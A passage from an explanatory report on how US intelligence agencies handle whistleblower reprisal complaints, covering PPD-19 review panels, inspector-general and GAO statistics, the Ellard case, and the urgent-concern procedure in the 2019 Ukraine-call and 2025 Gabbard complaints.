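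The IC IG then decides whether to convene a panel, a decision for which the 2020 guidance allowed another 45 days. Section 3236 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* leaves this entirely to the inspector general's discretion, so even a strong case does not entitle a reporter to a panel.

A panel has three members. The IC IG normally chairs it and picks the other two from the inspectors general of eleven departments and agencies. The inspector general of the agency that made the original decision cannot serve on the panel. If the IC IG has a conflict of interest, he or she must choose another chair and tell the congressional intelligence committees.

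The panel has 270 days to finish its review, up from 180 under PPD-19. The IC IG's *Semiannual Report* (2026) describes the panel's task as deciding whether the original decision involved "clear error". In ordinary legal usage, that requires more than the panel disagreeing with how the evidence was weighed. Complainants have no right to have the case considered afresh.

If the panel finds reprisal, it can recommend that the agency head return the analyst, as nearly as practicable, to the position she would have held without the reprisal, or reconsider her access to classified information. The agency head has 90 days to consider the recommendation and report what action, if any, the agency took, and can lawfully refuse the recommendation as long as the report is on time. If the agency head fails to report back, the Director of National Intelligence must notify the President.

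If every office took the full time these rules allow, the analyst would wait about 690 days, or nearly two years, from her complaint to the agency head's answer.

### The 190 allegations

In October 2016 the IC IG's office began an inspection of how six intelligence agencies were handling reprisal complaints. The office counted outcomes across all six but never published the count. The numbers come from internal memos that The Daily Beast saw and reported on in February 2018.

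The agencies' inspectors general received 190 allegations of reprisal from 2010 through 2016. They investigated 61 and ruled 57 unsubstantiated. They decided one case in favor of the whistleblower, at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), and it took 742 days. The Daily Beast gives separate figures for the three agencies with the most complaints. The row for the other three is the total minus those figures. It covers the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs spy satellites; the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses maps and imagery; and the office of the Director of National Intelligence.

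| Agency | Allegations received | Investigated | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 62 | 13 | 21% |
| NSA | 56 | 12 | 21% |
| DIA | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| NRO, NGA and the Director's office together | 22 | 17 | 77% |
| All six | 190 | 61 | 32% |

Of the 61 investigations, 57 did not substantiate the complaint and one upheld it. The article does not give the outcomes of the other three, which may still have been open, since one complaint from 2010 was awaiting a ruling, or may have ended without a finding. Another 129 allegations had not led to an investigation. The CIA had sent 21 of its complaints to other offices, mainly the equal employment opportunity office. If none of those 21 was also among the 61 investigations, there is no published explanation of why the remaining 108 allegations were not investigated.

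The one success amounts to about 0.5% of the 190 complaints and 1.6% of the 61 investigations. In the military in fiscal 2013, complaints were upheld in 4% of all closed cases and 19% of the full investigations by the Defense Department's inspector general. The comparison is rough because the intelligence count includes cases that were still open. But even if all three unexplained investigations had ended in the reporter's favour, about 2% of the intelligence complaints would have succeeded.

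In *National Security Whistleblowers* (2018), Colapinto, an advocate for whistleblowers, put the success rate at "about 0.05%", which is off by one decimal place. He argued that the result was predictable because agencies were judging claims against themselves, and he called for access to courts and juries. He cited a 1996 GAO conclusion that courts could hear such cases without exposing national secrets.

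Some of the 190 allegations came before mid-2013, when the government began to implement PPD-19, and the published figures do not separate them from later ones. The count is therefore an imperfect measure of the directive's effect. The inspectors nevertheless concluded in their draft that PPD-19 had had "no impact" on reprisal investigations. The count of one upheld complaint also excludes decisions made outside the six agencies' own offices, such as an external panel's 2016 finding against the NSA's inspector general.

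The inspectors' other findings help explain the low numbers. Agencies had no clear standard for reprisal investigations, and some offices were unsure what standard of proof to use. Most investigation manuals covered the subject only briefly. Inspectors general were judged mainly on the money they saved, while a successful reprisal claim could cost the government back pay and legal fees. Rob Johnson, a former deputy IC IG, confirmed that some offices had failed to interview witnesses they should have, or had let cases languish. He attributed some of the problems to the difficulty of starting a new policy and said the inspection was meant to establish whether they were systemic.

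While waiting for his own case to move forward, Pars took a temporary post in the IC IG's office and became one of the six inspectors. He did not tell his superiors there that he was suing the CIA for reprisal. When they found out in April 2017, the acting IC IG, Wayne Stone, sent him back to the CIA and halted the inspection the next day. The official explanation was that Pars's involvement had tainted it. Some former officials in the office thought Stone had used the conflict of interest as a pretext to suppress unwelcome results.

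Removing Pars was plainly right, as Johnson agreed, but the objection carries less weight against the draft's counts. Johnson said that one inspector could do very little to distort a report that relied on checkable numbers, and inspectors on loan from an agency did not conduct interviews at that agency. The draft's conclusions and wording are more open to challenge. One source told The Daily Beast that Pars himself had written a leaked memorandum saying that complainants had a "minimal chance" of timely and complete treatment.

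The office's general counsel, by contrast, had pressed for a quick evaluation that would affirm that PPD-19 was working, partly to protect the directive under a new president, according to a memorandum of a September 2016 planning meeting. The IC IG's office declined to comment on the article. A colleague forwarded it to the NRO's inspector general and wrote that it probably contained "no surprises", according to an email that the NRO (2019) later released. The inspector general replied only that she had already seen it.

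### What GAO found in 2020

In September 2020, GAO reported to Congress on investigations by the inspectors general of the CIA, DIA, NGA, NRO, NSA and the intelligence community as a whole (the IC IG). The six offices received 5,794 complaints in fiscal 2017 and 2018 and opened 960 investigations as a result, about one for every six complaints. These figures cover complaints of every kind, including security incidents that other offices had to report. GAO's public report does not give the rate at which the offices upheld reprisal claims, and it omits detailed statistics that the CIA, DIA, NGA and NRO regarded as sensitive.

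By August 2019 the offices had closed 873 of the 960 investigations. The average time to close a case ranged from 113 to 410 days by office. The other 87 cases had been open for an average of 589 days. Investigators said that reprisal cases were among the most complicated and often took longer, so these averages may understate the wait in reprisal cases. The CIA's office allowed up to 120 days of preliminary work before deciding whether to open a full investigation, while the DIA's allowed 10 days for complaints about events in the continental United States.

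GAO compared the offices with the professional standards that federal inspectors general set for themselves. Every office fell short somewhere.

| Practice | IC IG | CIA | DIA | NGA | NRO | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time target for all investigations | No | Yes | Yes | No | In draft | Yes |
| Regular updates to procedures | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Routine internal quality review | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
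| Routine external quality review | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Written plan required for each investigation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training plan linked to career stages | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Notices to reprisal complainants consistently on file | No cases to check | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

The NRO's office had the most gaps. It had last finalised its investigations manual in 2010, two years before PPD-19, and only one of the five investigators GAO interviewed there mentioned using it. GAO read the files of two reprisal cases and two senior-official cases there and found no written plan in any of them. Some NRO investigators thought experienced staff did not need one.

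The missing notices could harm complainants most directly. A person who does not know that a case has closed, or that an external panel exists, can easily miss the deadline. In one of four unsubstantiated reprisal cases at the DIA, GAO found no evidence that the office had told the complainant about the closure or the panel. In three cases at the NGA, investigators logged contact with the complainant but did not record whether anyone had explained the right to a panel. The NGA later found a memorandum explaining that right in one of the three. The samples are small, and an investigator may have given the information by telephone without noting it.

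The Defense Department policy that applied PPD-19 to the four defence intelligence agencies expired in January 2018. Officials in the department's inspector general's office said they expected the agencies to keep following it, but they had not told the agencies so. In July 2019, the offices signed an agreement that clarified who should notify whom.

GAO also found that supervisors had reviewed all 28 case files it examined, and all 39 investigators it interviewed were confident that their office's checks kept bias out. That confidence is weaker evidence than an outside review, which only the CIA's office routinely had. Since January 2019, the NSA's office has shown complainants its reasoning and tentative conclusions before rejecting a reprisal claim, so that they can correct errors or add evidence. The six offices accepted all 23 of GAO's recommendations.

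### The most recent figures

The IC IG's office investigates some reprisal complaints itself, mostly from people who work for the Director of National Intelligence. GAO found no reprisal investigations that the office had closed between October 2016 and March 2018. According to the IC IG, the office completed six between October 2025 and March 2026. It found five of the complaints unsubstantiated and partly upheld one.

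The partly successful complainant, an employee of the Director's office, had alleged unpaid work and two denied promotions in retaliation for a protected disclosure. The public report does not specify which allegation the investigators upheld. They sent the matter to the office's chief operating officer with one recommendation, which the report does not describe. One of the unsuccessful complainants was a contractor who alleged that two officials had cut off access to computer systems and recommended ending the contract. Four of the six cases have numbers beginning with 23, which suggests that they opened in 2023 and took more than two years.

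The office upheld one in six of the reprisal complaints it investigated, counting the partial success. The report does not say how many of all the complaints received alleged reprisal, so a rate per complaint can't be calculated. The office's hotline received 318 complaints in those six months, the most in any half-year since at least the start of fiscal 2023, but about a third came from members of the public.

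No current success rate appears to exist for the whole intelligence community, even inside the government. A 2019 law required a system for notifying the IC IG of whistleblower complaints at every agency. More than six years later, the office acknowledges that it still relies on manually compiled reports from the few inspectors general who take part, and that these reports are not timely enough to meet the law's requirements. It wants an automated system and has suggested that Congress fund one.

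Requests for external panels face a long queue. POGO reported that by December 2016 the IC IG had received about 18 requests for review, one of which had led to a panel that decided in the reporter's favor. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the office received five new requests, closed three and had 28 under evaluation. One panel was open but did not yet have its members. The IC IG's report gives no outcome for the three closed requests and records no panel decisions in those six months.

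Only five requests were new, so at least 23 of the 28 must have been waiting about six months or more. The guidance that GAO described in 2020 allowed 45 days to decide whether to convene a panel. At three closures every half-year, the office would need more than four years to clear the existing requests, even if it received no new ones.

A former intelligence employee complained that an officer had improperly denied someone a panel. The IC IG's office ruled that the former employee had no standing to use the urgent-concern procedure, but it reviewed how it handled panel requests. It concluded that it could run the process better by moving the work from its investigators to its lawyers.

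### The panel that ruled against an inspector general

The first external review panel heard a complaint against George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general, who was responsible for protecting the agency's whistleblowers. At a public discussion in 2014, Ellard had said "Snowden could have come to me" and argued that Snowden should have used the official channels.

According to Government Executive's *Why the NSA Inspector General Lost His Job (and Wants It Back)* (2016), an NSA employee had by then used an official channel, the Defense Department inspector general's hotline, to allege that the NSA overspent on a conference in Nashville. In 2013 Ellard learned who had made the call. The employee later complained that Ellard had retaliated by denying them a post in his office's investigations branch.

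The Defense Department's inspector general looked into the complaint and did not substantiate it. The employee then asked for an external review. The IC IG, Charles McCullough, agreed to convene a panel but stepped aside because he had once worked for Ellard as the NSA office's head of investigations. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, chaired the panel and chose the inspectors general of the CIA and the Treasury as the other members.

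The panel chose to hold its own inquiry and interview witnesses, though it could have approved the earlier investigation or sent it back. In May 2016, after eight months, it concluded that Ellard had retaliated. The NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, promptly notified Ellard that he proposed to dismiss him, and Ellard went on administrative leave.

By the time POGO broke the story in December 2016, three outsiders had overturned a decision by the largest inspector general's office in the Defense Department, and the new system seemed to have held a senior official to account. But Ellard had appealed to the Secretary of Defense, Ash Carter, who left office in January 2017 without deciding the case.

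According to a statement from Ellard's lawyer, reproduced in the Libertarian Institute's *The Curious Case Of Ex-NSA Inspector General George Ellard* (2017), the office of an assistant secretary of defense examined the allegation and rejected it. The office concluded that Ellard had played no part in the decision to deny the employee the post, and it called the panel's evidence of a retaliatory motive "so circumstantial and speculative that it lacks probity". It also considered his long career and excellent performance ratings. In July 2017 the Pentagon confirmed that the NSA still employed him, so The Daily Beast's later statement that Rogers had fired him is wrong. He held the agency's chair at the National War College.

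Outsiders cannot tell who was right about Ellard. The panel had interviewed witnesses, but the Defense Department's inspector general had earlier reached the opposite conclusion. When the article appeared, neither the panel's report nor the memorandum rejecting it was public, and the quotations from the memorandum came from the side it favoured. The procedure was still lopsided, because Ellard could take the panel's finding to another office in the department, whereas PPD-19 gives a whistleblower who loses before a panel no further appeal.

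The case also affected how other inspectors general saw the directive. Irvin McCullough of the Government Accountability Project, the son of the former IC IG, told The Daily Beast that the inspectors general had expected the first panel to judge a manager and disliked seeing it judge one of their own.

Rogers had 90 days from the panel's finding to decide on a remedy for the employee and discipline for Ellard. POGO could not establish what he offered the employee, if anything. The employee reportedly wrote answers to some of POGO's questions and asked the NSA for permission to release them, but the NSA had not given permission when POGO published its account.

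## Does a low rate of upheld complaints show that protection fails?

Military inspectors general upheld about 4% of the reprisal cases they closed in fiscal 2013 and 2014, and six intelligence agencies upheld one allegation out of 190. Critics take such figures as proof that investigators miss or excuse real reprisal, while officials say most complaints are weak or fall outside the law. The legal test may also be so hard to meet that genuine victims lose, or the law may deter the most blatant reprisals, so that mostly doubtful cases reach an investigator. All four explanations could be partly true, and the rate alone cannot show how much each matters.

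### Sixty upheld complaints in a thousand

Suppose that 1,000 people complain of reprisal and an inspector general upholds 60 of the complaints, or 6%. Only 60 complainants may have suffered reprisal, and the office detected every case. Or 300 may have suffered it, and the office missed 240 of them. If the office never upholds a false complaint, the rate equals the share of complaints that are genuine multiplied by the share of genuine complaints that the office detects, which is 0.06 × 1 in the first case and 0.30 × 0.20 in the second.

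An office can also wrongly uphold complaints. If 100 of 1,000 complaints are genuine and the office wrongly upholds 1% of the other 900, then nine of the 60 complaints it upholds are not genuine, and it has detected only 51 of the 100 that are.

The 940 rejected files contain the evidence that would distinguish the first two cases. A random sample of 100 would contain no reprisals in the first case and about 26 in the second. Outside investigators could re-examine such a sample without knowing the original decisions, since people who know a decision may defer to it. They might have to interview witnesses again, because many of the military files that GAO read lacked records of the key interviews.

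It would also help to know whether an outside body reverses decisions when it hears the same cases, whether different bodies reach different results under the same test, and what surveys find about people who suffered reprisal but never complained. Some evidence exists on each question, though none of it is as clean as a blind review.

### Weak complaints and complaints outside the law

In February 2018 the Army's inspector general, David Quantock, told a House subcommittee that "misuse of the whistleblower reprisal process" was a significant factor in the Army's 4% rate. According to Federal News Network, he said this typically happens when a senior official holds someone accountable for misconduct or poor performance after a protected communication, and the person then claims reprisal. Such cases surely occur, but a manager who retaliated would describe events the same way, so Quantock's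 description doesn't distinguish abusive complaints from genuine ones.

Officials had earlier told GAO that the "vast majority" of protected communications concerned minor personal matters. GAO's analysts checked this claim against the files for their 2012 review. POGO's *Letter to Pentagon Watchdog To Address Internal Misconduct Regarding Military Whistleblower Reprisal* (2016) reports that they found about 36% of complainants had raised only personal issues, 33% had reported waste, fraud or abuse, and 31% had done both. The officials were wrong about the proportions. The military statute may also cover a purely personal grievance.

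Better evidence that many complaints fall outside the law comes from the FBI, which has its own whistleblower statute. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, handles these complaints, and two of its offices closed 272 of them from 2018 through 2022. GAO reviewed a random sample of 119 in a 2024 report. The most common specific reason for closing a complaint, given for an estimated 28%, was that the employee had not disclosed a kind of wrongdoing that the rules cover. Equal employment matters, which have a separate process, accounted for 19%, and 15% involved no qualifying personnel action. The offices could give several reasons for one complaint.

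A complaint that the law does not cover may still come from someone who suffered retaliation. In an example from GAO, an FBI employee who faces retaliation for reporting wrongdoing to the human resources office has no right to a remedy, because that office is not an authorised recipient. Before a 2016 statute, most reports to an FBI employee's own supervisors were not protected either, and the Justice Department took seven years to update its regulations to match. A low rate of upheld complaints can therefore reflect a narrow law as well as weak complaints.

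### What a lighter burden of proof changes

Mandy Smithberger (2016) of POGO told Congress that the burden of proof on service members was one reason so few military complaints were upheld. If so, complaints should be upheld more often for people with a lighter burden, such as civil servants and contractors' employees, whose employers must prove their defence by clear and convincing evidence.

The Defense Department's inspector general handles both kinds of case, so we can compare them within a single office. In 2017, GAO published results for the civilian and contractor investigations that the office closed in fiscal years 2013 through 2015. The first row of the table combines the office's full investigations of military complaints from GAO's earlier review.

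| Who complained | Period | Full investigations | Upheld | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service members | Fiscal 2013 and 2014 | 39 | 5 | 13% |
| Civil servants | Fiscal 2013 to 2015 | 27 | 6 | 22% |
| Staff of military shops, clubs and similar bodies | Fiscal 2013 to 2015 | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| Employees of contractors and grant recipients | Fiscal 2013 to 2015 | 26 | 1 | 4% |
| Intelligence civilians and people with access to classified information | Fiscal 2013 to 2015 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
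| All civilians and contractors | Fiscal 2013 to 2015 | 103 | 12 | 12% |

The overall rates are almost the same, at 13% and 12%. Civil servants did best, but the office had selected their cases. It usually keeps only those that involve senior officials, retaliation for reporting sexual assault or other high-profile matters, and leaves the rest to the Office of Special Counsel. Contractors' employees also had the lighter burden, but only one of the 26 investigations into their complaints found in their favor. Their complaints also tended to be about different things. Contractors' employees accounted for all but six of the 224 alleged demotions, suspensions and dismissals in the civilian and contractor complaints, whereas service members most often complained of bad evaluations.

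The rate per complaint was much lower. The office upheld six of the 516 complaints it closed, or 1.2%, not counting those from civil servants, which it could decline at its discretion. The numbers are too small to rule out an effect of the burden of proof, but they don't suggest a large one.

The FBI files suggest that the burden may instead change the step at which complaints fail. FBI employees also have the lighter burden. Investigators closed an estimated 12% of FBI complaints because the personnel action would have happened anyway, compared with about 37% of military cases in fiscal 2013. Critics of the military test would predict a gap in this direction. But the two processes differ, because FBI investigators decide only whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that retaliation occurred.

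An FBI employee can take a rejected complaint to a second Justice Department office, which can order a remedy. Either side can then appeal to a third office. According to GAO, these two offices closed 50 complaints from 2018 through 2022. They ordered corrective action in four (8%), and 24 did not meet the threshold requirements. From 2009 to 2013, they closed only 16 complaints and ordered corrective action in three (19%).

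That apparent steep decline leaves out settlements, of which there were none in the earlier period and eight in the later one. With settlements included, 19% of complainants got something in the first period and up to 24% in the second. A single complaint can have both an order and a settlement, so some in the second period may be counted twice. The Defense Department's rates also leave out settlements. According to Fine, settled reprisal cases equalled or outnumbered completed investigations in the first years of the department's mediation programme. If the stronger complaints are more likely to settle, those left for investigators will be weaker.

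Private employees who bring claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also rarely win. Their claims go first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a Labor Department agency with no connection to the employer. *Unfulfilled Expectations*, a 2007 study by the law professor Richard Moberly, examined the early claims using more than 700 case files. According to The D&O Diary, a blog on corporate liability, the study covered 470 cases filed between August 2002 and July 2005, of which OSHA decided 361. The Employment Law Group, a law firm, reports that employees won 13 of those decisions, or 3.6%, and that 6.5% of those who appealed to the department's judges succeeded.

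Many claims failed on procedure or because they did not fit the statute's exact terms. But employers also won almost 90% of the cases in which OSHA considered causation, according to Compliance Week. Moberly concluded that OSHA was not applying the burden of proof properly. This inference is reasonable, since employers should find it hard to produce clear and convincing evidence so often, but it is not conclusive. Employers would also win most cases if most claims were weak, as corporate defence lawyers say they are.

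The rate did not improve later. By June 2010 the Labor Department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066, a success rate of 2.3%, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010), a nonprofit newsroom. A year later, the Center for Public Integrity (2011) gave the rate as below 2% in a headline. So neither a lighter burden nor an outside agency was enough to produce a high success rate.

### What second looks have found

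In 2011 the Defense Department's inspector general had a team re-examine 169 closed military reprisal cases. The team set 13 aside and disagreed with the office's decision in 74 of the remaining 156, or 47%. POGO reports that the team disagreed with 68% of the office's decisions not to investigate.

These figures from an internal review are hard to reconcile with the claim that almost all rejected complaints deserved rejection. They do not show that 47% of complainants suffered reprisal, because the office selected the cases, which may not have been typical, and judging that a complaint deserved investigation is not a finding of reprisal. Part of the disagreement was also about the law, since the team counted more actions as unfavourable personnel actions, such as early redeployment and letters of counselling.

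The inspector general's office also denied some contractors' employees an investigation by reading the law narrowly. The contractor statute protected reports to Defense Department employees responsible for "oversight or management" of a contract. In one case, according to POGO, the office rejected a complaint because the person who received the report was not responsible for both. The office later promised Congress that it would read the statute more broadly. In *Oversight of the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's Military Whistleblower*, Fine (2016) described another contractor complaint that his office had dismissed on "narrow, technical grounds". After members of Congress wrote to him, he reopened it along with a co-worker's related case.

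Some complaints looked weak because nobody had asked the complainant to explain them. The inspector general's manual required an interview before any decision on whether to investigate, and one investigator told GAO that only about half of complainants knew what they had to show. Yet from fiscal 2013 to 2015 the office turned away 63 complaints for which it had primary responsibility without completing this intake process. For 16 of them, the reasons for skipping intake did not match those officials had given GAO. In these cases, staff had usually decided from the written complaint that it lacked some element of reprisal. Officials later agreed that two of the 16 should have gone through intake, and they opened an investigation into a third after the complainant supplied more information.

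Three of the four supervisors who could turn complaints away were unsure whether there was a policy on doing so. One told GAO that the practice began as a way to save time. The office was more careful with complaints once it opened full investigations into them. Every full investigation file from fiscal 2015 contained sworn, recorded testimony from the complainant.

GAO also interviewed 28 investigators and supervisors in the unit, and eight said they had seen colleagues or managers act in ways they considered biased. GAO cautioned that these were opinions and did not show how many people were biased. The office kept no general record of when investigators withdrew from cases over conflicts of interest, so it could not easily check whether the eight were right.

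The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's hearing record, *Oversight of the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's Military Whistleblower* (2016), includes POGO's comparison of the department's inspector general with those of the military services, which apply the same statute. Over about four years, the services investigated 53% of the military complaints they received and upheld 5.9%, while the department's office investigated 8.2% and upheld 1%. POGO found this surprising because people generally consider the service offices less independent.

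Fine replied that POGO had counted as dismissals the complaints that his office referred to the services. His objection is serious, since a referred complaint can still succeed. The services' figure is also unreliable, because staff had recorded many preliminary inquiries as full investigations. The comparison therefore does not show how Fine's office and the services would have decided the same complaints.

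Two bodies did reach opposite conclusions in one case discussed at the hearing. In 2011 an anonymous complainant falsely accused Rear Admiral Brian Losey, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa, of flying his daughter to Germany at public expense. Subordinates later alleged that Losey had retaliated against people he suspected of complaining. The Navy investigated and cleared him. But after five investigations over more than four years, the department's inspector general found that some of his actions were reprisals. The Navy reviewed and rejected that finding. Losey lost his promotion after a group of senators intervened.

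Fine told the committee that he thought the evidence was strong, and cited witnesses who said that Losey had asked staff to find out who had complained. The subcommittee's chairman, Ron DeSantis, thought the investigators had interpreted some of the evidence in the way least favourable to Losey. Losey denied making the most threatening remark attributed to him. The case had about 100 witnesses and 30,000 pages of documents. If two offices can disagree after that much work, investigators probably make some errors in ordinary cases too, and those errors can favour either side.

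Department officials have overturned other findings that favoured the people who reported, and Fine described three such cases in 2020. In one, a supervisor dismissed an employee of a military child and youth centre who had reported safety and other violations, within a day of learning of an inspector general's inquiry. The inspector general upheld the employee's reprisal complaint. After almost three years of inaction, the department closed the matter as unsubstantiated, for reasons Fine found unpersuasive. A reversal like this is weak evidence that the original finding was wrong, because the reviewers worked for the organisation that would have had to provide the remedy.

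### The inspectors general's defence and the charge of misconduct

In one half-year reporting period in 2016, the Defense Department's inspector general closed 350 reprisal complaints, dismissing 305 without an investigation and upholding one, according to Federal News Network's *DoD IG says low funding partly to blame for delayed whistleblower investigations* (2016). Fine defended the record by saying that investigators must follow the facts in each case and cannot aim for a rate. He said that critics often accused his office of both a whitewash and a witch hunt in the same case.

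He was right that a target rate would be a mistake, since an office could meet it by upholding bad complaints. POGO had itself written that proposing a "correct" rate "comes at the issue the wrong way". But in 2018 its policy director, Liz Hempowicz, cited an Office of Special Counsel estimate that a healthy process upholds 6 to 8% of complaints. That benchmark comes from civil servants' cases, so it is a poor guide to the share a military office should uphold.

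POGO's most serious charge, made in a March 2016 letter to Fine, was that managers and staff in the unit responsible for reprisal cases "may have purposely altered records to mislead GAO investigators". GAO had found that staff added key documents after closure in 77% of the cases closed in fiscal 2013. In 83% they had changed data such as the filing date, the investigating organisation or the result code. In September 2013 managers had told investigators to stop other work and fill gaps in closed files. POGO says they did so again after Congress asked GAO for another review, and that some instructions singled out files GAO was going to examine.

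Fine told the House committee that the staff were moving existing paper records into a new electronic system and that GAO knew this. GAO's representative, Lori Atkinson, confirmed the percentages but said she could not speak to intent. Smithberger said whistleblowers who had talked to POGO believed the intent was to mislead GAO. The timing is suspicious, since moving paper records would not by itself explain why staff waited until an audit was coming, but it doesn't prove that anyone invented evidence. In fiscal 2015, GAO still found late additions in 48% of the fully investigated civilian and contractor files. On average, the last change came 228 days after the case closed.

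The changes to result codes affect the published rates most. If staff relabel a dismissed complaint as a full investigation, the rate per investigation falls even though nothing changes for the complainant. The rate per complaint stays the same, which is one reason to prefer it. POGO asked the office to report substantiation per complaint. It also credited the office for publishing its statistics, which few other inspectors general did.

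### People who never complain

A law that works can produce the same statistics as one that people have stopped trusting. Suppose that 300 people suffer reprisal in a year and all of them complain, another 700 people complain mistakenly, and the investigating office detects half of the genuine cases. It upholds 150 of 1,000 complaints, or 15%. If a tougher penalty then prevents 200 of the 300 reprisals, the office receives 800 complaints and upholds 50, or about 6%. The figures would be the same if all 300 reprisals still happened but 200 of the victims didn't complain because they no longer trusted the channel.

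The number of complaints is not enough to tell which is happening. The Defense Department's inspector general received 180 reprisal complaints in the half-year to March 1997 and 797 in the half-year to March 2016, according to Fine. Total complaints rose from 1,205 in fiscal 2015 to 2,025 in fiscal 2019. If deterrence were the main influence, we would expect complaints to fall. But better publicity could have brought in more people even as reprisals became rarer, and Hempowicz argued that reprisal complaints naturally increase when more people report wrongdoing.

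Some evidence suggests that people stay silent. Smithberger told the House committee that whistleblowers often mention the prosecution of Thomas Drake, the former NSA official, as a reason to expect their careers to end. The surveys in which a quarter of the inspector general's own staff feared reprisal also suggest this, but fear may be higher or lower than the real risk. To estimate how many complaints are missing, researchers would have to ask employees whether they had seen serious wrongdoing, whether they reported it, what happened to them afterwards, and whether they then filed a reprisal complaint.

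## Can leaders block a report or weaken the office that receives it?

Even if a whistleblower suffers no reprisal, the report may never reach anyone who can act on it. The person accused may control the next step in the procedure or be able to replace the official who receives the report. Both problems have arisen in the intelligence community, although in 1998 Congress gave intelligence employees a legal way to bypass their superiors.

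### The urgent-concern procedure

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets intelligence employees and contractors report an "urgent concern" to Congress without leaking secrets. DeVine, drawing on the statutes, defines this mainly as a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. It must be a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about policy. Lying to Congress about an intelligence activity also counts, as does reprisal against someone who has reported an urgent concern.

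The employee reports first to the agency's own inspector general or to the IC IG, who covers the whole intelligence community. The complaint then passes through the agency head or, if it was made to the IC IG, through the Director of National Intelligence.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the complaint appears credible and, if so, send it to the agency head | Inspector general | 14 days | The inspector general rejects it or cannot tell |
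| Forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments | Agency head | 7 days | The agency head argues that the law does not cover it, or that the president may keep it secret |
| If the inspector general did not find it credible or did not pass it on accurately, give notice of a plan to contact the committees directly | Employee | No limit | The employee gives up |
| Tell the employee how to contact the committees securely | Agency head | No limit | The agency head does not reply |

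The inspector general must tell the employee about each action within three days. The employee may tell a member of either committee that a complaint exists and when it was filed, but not what it contains. Courts cannot review how officials handle a complaint under the procedure.

An agency head with a conflict of interest is supposed to return the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it to the Director of National Intelligence or, for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, the Secretary of Defense. This could help an employee who accuses the head of the CIA, if the head admits the conflict, but not one who accuses the Director of National Intelligence.

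A separate 2010 provision requires the IC IG to notify the committees immediately of any disagreement with the Director that the two cannot resolve.

### The complaint about the call with Ukraine

In August 2019 an intelligence employee complained about President Trump's July 25 phone call with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The employee alleged that Trump had pressed Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, and Biden's son. The IC IG, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent within the 14 days he was allowed. On August 26 he wrote to the acting Director, Joseph Maguire, who then had a week to forward it.

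Maguire instead asked the White House Counsel's Office whether executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications from Congress, covered the call. The office replied that the privilege covered much of the complaint. So lawyers serving the president, whom the complaint accused, helped decide whether Congress would see it.

Maguire's office also consulted the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the executive branch on the law. On September 3, OLC concluded that Maguire had no duty to forward the complaint. It reasoned that the president was not a member of the intelligence community and that his conversation with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity under the Director's authority. Atkinson had argued that the Director was responsible for helping to protect elections from foreign interference, and pointed out that the Director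 had created a post for election threats six days before the call.

Maguire could have accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of "intelligence activity", which was the more natural one, and still forwarded the complaint. Atkinson told the House intelligence committee that earlier Directors had sent Congress even complaints that the IC IG did not consider urgent. Maguire later acknowledged that he had departed from past practice and called the circumstances "unprecedented".

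Congress learned of the complaint because Atkinson used the provision on unresolved disagreements. In early September he told the committee that the complaint existed, without revealing its contents. Maguire forwarded it on September 25, once the White House had released its own record of the call. Atkinson had written to him 30 days earlier. The House impeached Trump in December.

Congress later closed part of the gap with two laws. The one for fiscal year 2022 gave inspectors general "sole authority" to decide what counts as an urgent concern, and the one for fiscal year 2023 removed the requirement that the matter fall under the Director's authority. These changes make it harder for the Justice Department to overrule an inspector general as it did in 2019. Neither law settled what happens when a president claims executive privilege.

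Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020. Six years later, the office of Tulsi Gabbard, Director of National Intelligence in Trump's second term, asked the Justice Department to investigate the complaint and Atkinson's handling of it. Such referrals are rare for whistleblowers or inspectors general, according to Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump's 2019 impeachment*. When asked which laws anyone had broken, Gabbard said she was leaving that to the lawyers. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, predicted that the referral would "amount to nothing" but would frighten future whistleblowers.

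The administration set out its case in an ODNI press release, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), which accuses Atkinson of relying on second-hand evidence and politically biased witnesses. He interviewed only four people and never asked for the White House's record of the call. The whistleblower also didn't tell investigators about an earlier contact with Democratic committee staff, and admitted it only after the press reported it.

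The omission is a fair reason to criticise the reporter's candour, and Atkinson could at least have asked for the record. But he had 14 days and only had to decide whether the complaint appeared credible. The definition of an urgent concern does not require first-hand knowledge, and Congress could check the complaint against the record once the White House released it. The press release also faults Atkinson for ignoring the Justice Department's opinion, but that opinion concerned Maguire's duty to forward the complaint. Atkinson had a separate duty to report his disagreement with Maguire.

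### The complaint about Gabbard

In mid-April 2025, another intelligence employee sent the IC IG's office a one-page complaint. Whistleblower Aid (2026), a legal group that represents the employee, says the page left out the most secret material because the employee did not know who would read it. Investigators then asked for the evidence, and the employee completed the complaint on May 21. It alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report "for political purposes", and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department, also for political reasons.

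On June 4 the acting IC IG, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she could not tell whether they were credible. The employee therefore had the right to approach Congress directly, and gave notice on June 6. Johnson's office asked Gabbard's office for security directions the same day.

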